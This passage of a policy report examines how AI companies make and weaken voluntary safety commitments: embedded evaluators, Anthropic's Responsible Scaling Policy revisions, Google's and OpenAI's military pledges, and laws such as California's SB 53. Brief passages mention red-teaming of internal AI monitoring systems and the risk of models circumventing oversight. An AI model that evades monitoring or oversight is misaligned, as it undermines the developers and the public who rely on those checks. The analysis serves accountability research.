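OpenAI started from a weaker position. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined outside assessments as evaluations of its models, not of the company. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text before publication. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

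| Question | Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | OpenAI and four assessors, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How much can evaluators see? | About as much as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope |
| Can the company block a report? | No | No, assessors publish independently |
| What can it redact? | Material in preset categories; Anthropic decides what fits them | Confidential information |
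| Can it delay a report? | Anthropic has announced no such right | It can request a delay |
| Can it end the access? | No minimum term announced | No minimum term announced |
| Is the contract public? | Apparently not | Apparently not |

OpenAI's terms are a clear improvement on June's, because an assessor no longer needs its approval to publish. OpenAI's right to request a delay is worth little to it if the assessor may refuse, but otherwise OpenAI could hold back a critical report until after it has released the model in question. Only the contracts can settle whether an assessor may refuse, and what happens when a company wants an evaluator to leave.

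The first test of Anthropic's terms came within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions on risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

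METR reported that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", which is much broader than the preset categories in the October announcement. The assessment may have run under separate terms, or the categories may be very wide. The announcement alone would have led readers to expect a fuller report.

Even so, the access revealed information that a search of public documents could not. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR compared that statement with a private version of the report, where Anthropic was less certain and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. From one indicator in the private version, METR calculated a factor of 1.97. METR also reports that, earlier in 2026, one of its employees spent three weeks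 attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which scoring Anthropic's published security policies would not have revealed.

Amodei's promise can be split into indicators like those of the White House study:

| Part of the promise | Evidence from October and November 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Employee-like access for outside evaluators | Anthropic announced it, and METR published an assessment based on high access | Yes |
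| Evaluators verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments | METR's November assessment answers a different question, how fast research is moving | Not yet |
| Evaluators report incidents | An incident report by an embedded evaluator would be the evidence | Open |
| The access is "ongoing" | Two months is too short to tell | Open |

### How independent the evaluators are

A month before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges argued that METR has too few staff, too many social ties to the industry, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of them. Gyges pointed out that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

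The October terms address part of this, since Anthropic can no longer quietly suppress a finding, but they do not address the point about revocation. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank examiner's authority comes from a statute and the bank cannot send the examiner away. METR has also made concessions to keep companies willing to take part, such as letting participants drop out without public notice for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If the 2026 agreements have a similar clause, the end of an evaluator's access might not become public.

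Funding for evaluators is a further difficulty. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic, however, pays the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business will also embed evaluators. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That is a small sum for a firm of Accenture's size, so Accenture would not depend on Anthropic financially. But Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it a reason to avoid alarming them.

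Evaluators also have no agreed method. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare and that repeating a test may require a model's weights. If METR and Apollo reached different conclusions about OpenAI, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the difference came from the company or the methods.

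### The case for voluntary commitments

The best argument for voluntary commitments is that companies can make them quickly. The first seven companies signed the White House's commitments eight months after the release of ChatGPT, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. Anthropic's evaluators started work about a month after Amodei's essay.

Wang and colleagues add that voluntary commitments let companies try different ways of meeting a goal without designing everything to minimize legal risk, and apply one approach across countries with different laws. They acknowledge that there is little evidence yet on whether voluntary or mandatory rules work better. They found large differences between companies, which could result from either experimentation or neglect.

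Voluntary promises can also serve as drafts of later rules. The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul are now compulsory for large developers in some places. The pledges may have prepared the way for these laws, but legislators might have required frameworks anyway. The White House's commitments are a clearer case of learning from earlier pledges. In 2023, the White House asked companies that barely develop models to protect model weights. In its 2024 commitments on sexual images made without consent, it gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations to match their platforms.

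Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest a public report, for example six months after signing, on what each company did and whether it would have done so without the pledge. Some companies already publish part of this. Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments on a web page beside the actions it has taken on each, which makes its claims easier to dispute.

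The pledge to embed evaluators may be the next to become a rule. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support these evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Its own evaluators would gain the most from a rule that stopped a company from ending their access at will.

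## Tracking promises that were later weakened

Companies keep editing their policies after their voluntary commitments are scored, so a score only reflects the policies at one moment. A rollback is an edit that removes an earlier promise, narrows it or makes it conditional. The new page rarely shows the old wording, so finding a rollback requires a copy of each version and a consistent way to grade the changes.

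### How to compare two versions

Saved copies need dates, because version numbers are unreliable. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve AI developers' safety frameworks and found nine cases where a company changed the text but kept the same web address or version label. Two of the nine changes materially altered a commitment. Companies also take old texts down. Anthropic publishes a changelog for its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers its legal obligations, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so only someone who saved them can check the changelog against them.

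The checker then looks for the new counterpart of each old promise and marks any promise that has vanished or appeared. For each change, it helps to ask whether some conduct that would have broken the old text is acceptable under the new one. A change that does not strengthen the promise gets one of five grades:

- Clarification: the wording changes, but the same conduct breaks both versions.
- Relocation: the promise moves to another document, which may be harder to find or easier to change. Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits into its compliance framework in 2026, and Zhu found that its account of the revision never connected the two.
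- Narrowing: the promise covers fewer cases or sets a lower or vaguer standard. Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up research, with "2x" the 2020 to 2024 rate as its example. The next version compared only with "historical rates", while the announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened".
- New condition: the promise now depends on something else, which may be the company's own choice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that xAI used "would" for its commitments in February 2025 and "may" in August.
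- Removal: the promise disappears and nothing replaces it.

The record should also show whether the company announced the change, what reason it gave, and whether the original text allowed the change. Announcements are a poor guide to what changed. Zhu counted 392 material changes across eight revisions for which companies published some account. The accounts omitted 30% of the changes and gave only the general subject of another 34%, without identifying which promise had changed or in what direction. Among weakened promises, 70% were either omitted or described only by general subject, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

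Zhu also reports that 75% of the changes to existing promises weakened, removed or relocated them. Including the 173 new promises lowers the share to 48%, although a new promise doesn't necessarily make up for a lost one. Zhu was the only human coder and used Claude models for the first pass and the reliability checks, so the study used Anthropic's own products to help assess Anthropic's policy. Two other Claude models produced similar totals on a sample, but their labels often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly.

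### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

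Anthropic has revised the policy many times since then. The most important changes were:

| Version | Change | Grade | In Anthropic's account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months instead of every three | Narrowing | Yes |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Safeguards may fall if a rival lacks equivalent ones | New condition | Not in the changelog |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more duty to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | Removal | Yes |
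| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers insiders who can get access to systems that process model weights | Narrowing | Yes |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A promise to delay applies only in two situations that depend on rivals | New condition | Only in general terms |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause in other cases | Clarification | Yes |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust approves outside reviewers | Strengthening | Yes |
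| 3.4, July 2026 | At least 200 employees see unredacted risk reports, instead of all cleared staff | Narrowing | Yes |

The promise about finances had also disappeared by version 2.2. The changelog mentions "a number of changes" to the procedural commitments but not the removal of this promise.

Some of the changes came before or after Anthropic had difficulty meeting the old rule. Anthropic disclosed on its policy updates page (2026) that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and explained that the longer interval would avoid rushed work. The change on insiders took effect eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic's reason was that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risks ASL-3 addressed.

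Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still provided that if a new model became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. It turned the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and added that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

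Anthropic still promises, in an appendix, to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no rival will soon match it. The second is when there is strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic has not promised to delay if it is level with a careless rival, which may well be the most likely situation.

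"Highly capable" means that a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which the company originally described as compressing two years of progress into one. In July 2026 it added that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it otherwise would be but the overall pace is constant or slowing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explains that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. The July change either clarified or narrowed the trigger, depending on how one read the earlier, ambiguous wording. The change matters because by August Anthropic's estimates of how much AI was speeding up its research were approaching a factor of two.

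Anthropic justified the rewrite by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. It argued that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that tests were too ambiguous to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and one company could not meet the highest security standards alone. The announcement does not use the word "pause". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

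In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research center GovAI, Williams and Freund largely accept this reasoning. They note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a costly pause. They worry most that, without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. They add that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report calling the risk high while justifying release will not have the same effect.

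Anthropic credits its original policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. If rivals copy Anthropic's promises, they may copy its rollbacks too, and the argument that one company's restraint changes little becomes weaker. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause near danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). This doesn't show that any of them copied Anthropic, and AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* attributes the trend to competition and profit.

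Before the rewrite, Anthropic had no legal duty to outsiders to pause. The policy allowed amendments with the board's approval after consultation with the trust, and the new version can be changed the same way. The directors could have voted the rewrite down, and the trust could have filled its board seats with directors who would. A deception claim would have been hard to win, because Anthropic published the new text on the day it took effect. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, but it does not let the state veto those changes.

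### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose "principal purpose" was to injure people and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

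On February 4, 2025, Google replaced its AI principles and dropped the list, removing its earlier commitments on weapons and surveillance. The new text calls for "appropriate human oversight" and for alignment with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but it bans no application. In a post published the same day, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. The post did not mention that the list was gone.

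Google's original pledge was narrower than many people remembered. It did not rule out systems that could help an army fight but had another main purpose, and Google had said in 2018 that it would continue other work with the military. The page also included the caveat that "this list may evolve", so the text allowed the change.

Google had no legal duty to keep the list, and it had already demoted its 2004 motto with little difficulty. After the change, only ordinary law limited its military work. Stockholders had little power to object, because Alphabet's founders hold a majority of the votes. Employees had the most influence, since their protest had produced the pledge, but they could have gained a right to enforce it only by persuading Google to put the ban in a contract.

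### OpenAI's military ban and its computing power

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The rewritten policies still told users not to "develop or use weapons" but no longer mentioned "military and warfare". Under the new wording, an army could become a customer for help with logistics, which the old rule prohibited.

OpenAI said the rewrite made its policies clearer. The news site The Intercept reported the missing phrase two days later. OpenAI then explained that some national security work fitted its mission, such as its work on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. That is a reasonable argument for changing the rule, but it also shows that the edit did more than clarify the rule, so the correct grade is narrowing.

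The old ban on military use was part of OpenAI's usage policies, which are rules that customers accept, not promises to the public. A military customer therefore owed a duty to OpenAI, which could waive it. The remaining weapons rule works the same way. Only the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which still managed the whole business at the time, could have insisted on the ban.

OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research looked much easier to check because it included a number. In July 2023 the company announced a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote that it had been "sailing against the wind" and had struggled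 to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%.

OpenAI never edited the announcement, so comparing versions would have missed this rollback. The only way to catch it was to ask how much computing power the team was using. Even then, the wording left room for argument. "Secured to date" fixed the amount as of July 2023, so if OpenAI's computing power had since grown fivefold, the promised amount would have been only 4% of the new total. OpenAI could also argue, at least until it dissolved the team, that most of the computing power would come later in the four-year period.

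The public had no legal claim to the computing power OpenAI promised for safety research, before or after the promise was weakened. A researcher who had left another job because of the promise might have had a claim, since courts sometimes enforce promises that people reasonably relied on. The likely remedy would have been money for that researcher, not the computing power. The nonprofit's board could have ordered OpenAI to provide the computing power, but there is no public sign that it did.

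### Clauses that depend on rivals

A company can also reserve the right, in the promise itself, to relax safeguards if a rival does not match them. Anthropic's policy is an example of how such a clause can expand.

In a footnote to the 2023 version, Anthropic wrote that a danger from other companies' language models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom." The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

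Version 2 largely reversed this. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government for regulation, but it no longer had to consult any government first. The clause was in a footnote to the rule on amending the policy.

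Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had "always" included language warning that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is true of version 2 but overstated for version 1, which allowed Anthropic to do so only in an emergency. Karnofsky also conceded that the policy had easily given the impression of a binding commitment.

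Anthropic made the 2026 rewrite under its general power to amend the policy, not under the footnote about rivals. It wrote that the situation it feared, a careful company pausing while others raced ahead, "has not yet arisen". The footnote limited Anthropic less than it appeared to, because the company could amend the policy whatever its rivals did.

OpenAI has had a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework since April 2025. Two such clauses can trigger each other. If one company lowers its safeguards because it believes a rival is about to release a dangerous model without them, the rival can cite that change as a reason to lower its own, even if the original belief was wrong.

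A condition can also trigger a stricter commitment, as in Anthropic's promise to delay if all rivals with highly capable models have strong safeguards. The promise doesn't apply if even one of those rivals lacks them. If five rivals each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Companies influence one another, so the real figure could be higher or lower. Anthropic would also need "strong evidence" about its competitors' safeguards, which companies usually keep partly secret.

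Legally, a clause like this mostly protects the company. Someone who relied on the stricter safeguards would have a weak deception claim if the same document had warned that the company might relax them. Version 3.0 added a useful check by requiring both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to explicitly approve the risk report when a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed. The trust could refuse, but the board only has to consult the trust before amending this rule.

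### Promises that companies kept

In May 2025 Anthropic kept a promise even though doing so had become expensive. Its policy required it to treat a model as dangerous if it could not show that the model was well below a threshold. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, so it applied the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, including new classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. Eight days before applying them, Anthropic had made the security standard a little easier to meet, and it later described the costs as reasonable. Still, the rule made the company act before it had proof of danger.

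In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court. The company kept its promise on these limits despite the penalties, in the same week that it loosened another promise by rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy.

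The legal form may be part of the explanation. Anthropic's limits on military use were in its agreement with the government, so the Pentagon could not remove them without Anthropic's consent, whereas nobody outside Anthropic had to approve its new safety policy. But Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms voluntarily, since no member of the public could have stopped it from accepting them.

### Timing and the limits of the sample

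Competition is the reason companies give most openly, and both Anthropic and Google cited it. The Midas Project logs changes to AI companies' policies, and its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern of failures when commitments conflict with shipping a model. Contracts are a plausible motive for the changes on military use. OpenAI was already working with DARPA when it edited its rule, and in the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI and Google contracts worth up to $200 million each. Google's contract came five months after it dropped its list.

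The evidence on funding is weaker. Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round 12 days before its rewrite, but it raises money so often that most major decisions will fall near a funding round. The timing of its smaller edits is more informative. Less than two months before activating ASL-3, Anthropic dropped its duty to define the next level's tests. It also narrowed the security standard eight days before releasing the first model that needed it. The company may have loosened its rules when they were about to become burdensome, or it may have learned what they required only when it had to apply them. The dates alone can't show which explanation is right, but records of its internal discussions could help.

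These cases also come from only three companies, and most are well known because a promise was weakened. Promises that companies keep rarely make the news, so the cases cannot show how often promises fail or whether companies that make no promises behave any better. Zhu's study reduces this problem by comparing whole documents, but only seven of its twelve companies had published more than one labeled version. It also doesn't compare AI companies with other industries, so it cannot show whether they weaken their safety policies unusually often.

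## Laws that attach penalties to company promises

In February 2026, Anthropic was able to drop its promise to pause because nobody outside the company had a right to enforce it. A legislature can make such promises enforceable without writing its own technical safety rules. It can require companies to publish their rules and follow them, and let an official sue if they don't. The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a version of this in 1982, called "enforced self-regulation", in which a government agency had to approve each company's rules first. The state AI laws leave out that approval step, so companies still choose how much to promise.

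### How California's SB 53 works

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. A small lab can therefore become large when a big company buys it. SpaceX's purchase of xAI is an example.

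A large developer must publish on its website a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. The statute sets no minimum for any of them, so a company could describe its approach to outside testing as deciding case by case.

The company must then "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework. The official summary at the top of the bill leaves out "comply with", so a reader who stopped there would miss the words that make a company's own policy enforceable. The duty is still only as strong as the sentences in the policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to satisfy this law, has both firm and empty ones:

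| What the framework provides | What would break it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A model with unacceptable remaining risk "is not deployed" without further safeguards | Releasing a model that OpenAI's own assessment had found too risky | Internal risk assessments |
| Material updates "will be presented" to the Safety and Security Committee | Changing the framework without showing the committee | Committee records |
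| OpenAI publishes its reasons for material updates within 30 days | Missing the deadline | Dated copies of the page |
| OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts | Nothing | None |

SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a developer manages it, and about whether a large developer follows its framework. "Catastrophic risk" covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The exemption applies only to statements, so a company that sincerely but wrongly believed it was following its framework could escape a penalty for saying so and still face one for the breach.

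Companies may weaken their frameworks if they publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company that releases a model in breach of its framework has broken the law, even if it amends the framework afterwards. A company that amends its framework before the release probably has not, though the public might learn of the change only after the release. The attorney general could argue that the published version binds the company until it publishes a new one, but the law's text doesn't settle this.

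Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the final amendments. For the smallest company in the "large" group, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Anthropic raised about 81,000 times the maximum penalty in its stock market listing. If a court found that a company broke its own safety policy, the company could lose more money through lost customers or investor lawsuits than through the penalty.

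The attorney general will often need help from inside the company, since most of the evidence in the table is private. SB 53 protects employees who report a violation to him and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The same late amendments removed the protection for contractors who report violations. Companies also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, but these are confidential.

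### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois have since passed their own versions.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had set these maximums at $10 million and $30 million. California's fines were also reduced before its law was final.

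Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028, which no other state required when the governor signed the law in July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A draft of California's SB 53 also included yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Those audits would have started in 2030, two years later than in Illinois, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. An auditor who can read internal risk assessments could catch breaches that an attorney general would otherwise hear about only from a whistleblower. How much the audits catch will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, a problem the voluntary evaluators also face.

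The EU's AI Act puts safety duties directly on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they meet those duties. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

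The European Commission can fine a signatory for breaching the Act, but not for breaking the Code alone. It has to take the signatory's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. Since August 2026 the maximum has been 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $40 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $1.2 billion, which is 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation.

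Signatories give their full framework to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary. OpenAI states that its Frontier Governance Framework is the public summary of a separate Safety and Security Framework, so the AI Office may hold firmer promises than the public can read. The Code also shapes how companies write their frameworks. METR (2025) drafted a sample framework for a hypothetical developer, mainly from the Code's safety chapter. OpenAI's document follows the same sequence of identifying a risk, analyzing it and deciding whether to accept it.

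### OpenAI's two safety frameworks

If a law penalizes companies for breaking their promises but sets no minimum for what they must promise, the easiest way to avoid a penalty is to promise less. When California's SB 53 took effect, OpenAI already had a safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It kept that policy and published the narrower Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the law.

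Not For Private Gain calls the newer document "watered-down" and identifies four subjects on which it is weaker:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Halting development | At the Critical level, "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Blocks deployment if the risk is unacceptable, with no express rule to stop development |
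| Outside testing | OpenAI "will work with third-parties" if it decides a model needs deeper tests and they are "available and feasible" | OpenAI "may" ask for outside input |
| Internal use | Covers significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use | Covers internal use "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight |
| Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders | Approves threat models and judges whether safeguards are sufficient | Makes recommendations and can propose changes to the framework |

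The most serious difference is over stopping development. Both documents describe the most dangerous level of hacking ability in nearly identical words. In the older one, reaching that level triggers a halt. The newer one calls the level Tier 3 and attaches no particular consequence to it.

The gap on outside testing is smaller than the critics suggest, because the older promise applies only when OpenAI decides that a model warrants the tests. OpenAI has a firmer duty under the EU Code, which expects signatories to use independent outside evaluators unless a model is as safe as one they have already assessed or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The advisory group has also lost less than the table implies, because OpenAI's leadership already made the final decision under the older framework.

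OpenAI's newer framework may cover internal use too narrowly to satisfy SB 53, the law it was written to meet. The law requires the company to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk of a model circumventing oversight. OpenAI's text covers only that risk.

In other respects the newer document is broader. It covers harmful manipulation, a category that OpenAI called persuasion and dropped from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. It also uses California's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

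OpenAI (2026) explained on May 28 that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements, and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific regulations. This split is reasonable, because a company that could be fined for breaking any promise would soon make fewer ambitious ones, and a separate voluntary policy leaves it room to promise more. But the rule about halting development is now in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can break at less legal risk.

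California's attorney general could argue that SB 53 makes both OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its newer document binding. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description whatever OpenAI calls it. OpenAI also wrote that the two documents "together describe" its practices, and the newer one refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on deployment. The attorney general could also use SB 53's ban on misleading statements, since a public assurance that OpenAI follows the Preparedness Framework is a statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. No court has ruled on either argument.

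### Whether either document has changed

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains no safeguards for the Critical level. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 18, 2026, it disclosed that its Astra model might have reached it in cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve our Preparedness Framework", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way.

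OpenAI did not update its framework as quickly as it developed the model. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the model's Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release under the existing framework. Not For Private Gain found that month that the framework's text had not changed since April 2025. By September 28, OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It has since released the model, which its *Safety overview* describes as its first at the Critical level.

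OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, explains the company's current safeguards from training to release. It does not revise either framework, and no new version of either appears to have come out by early December 2026.

OpenAI "commits to ensuring" that its newer framework stays up to date with its policies for complying with the California and EU rules. In August the company introduced stricter isolation and monitoring for its most capable models. If those measures are part of how it manages catastrophic risk under SB 53, leaving them out of the framework for long could breach a promise that California can enforce.

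### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke SB 53. The complaint relied on the Preparedness Framework because OpenAI's newer framework did not exist yet.

Under that framework, a model with High cyber capability needs safeguards "against misalignment" before large-scale use inside the company. These protect against a model that takes harmful actions on its own initiative. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had not put them in place. Fortune reported at the time that OpenAI rejected the claim and considered the rule's wording ambiguous. OpenAI read the rule as requiring the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of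 actions without human direction. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

The Midas Project's reading fits the text slightly better. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear in the column describing the risk, and the column listing the required safeguards has no such condition. OpenAI's reading has some logic, because a model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to cause serious harm by itself. Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it. SB 53 has no equivalent rule for frameworks, so a company may benefit from its own vague drafting.

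No lawsuit, fine or public finding appears to have followed by early December 2026. Only the attorney general can take the case to court, and the law doesn't require him to answer a complaint. His office told Fortune that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the lack of public action doesn't mean he cleared OpenAI.

A similar complaint would be harder to win today because OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework omits the rule on misalignment safeguards and commits the company only to "appropriate" mitigations. OpenAI published the framework three months after the complaint, but the timing is weak evidence that it was responding to the complaint, since the EU Code and SB 53 would have given it reason to write one anyway.

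### When a broken promise is deceptive

A company's promise can also have legal consequences where no AI law applies. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone, and it normally treats safety claims as material.

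Breaking a promise becomes deceptive when the company never meant to keep it, or when it keeps advertising the promise after it has stopped keeping it. Suppose a developer's website promises that outside experts test every model before release. If the developer skips the tests for one model and leaves the page up, it misleads customers who rely on the page. If it first removes the promise and announces the change, later customers have little basis for complaint. A general claim such as "we take safety seriously" is too vague to be false.

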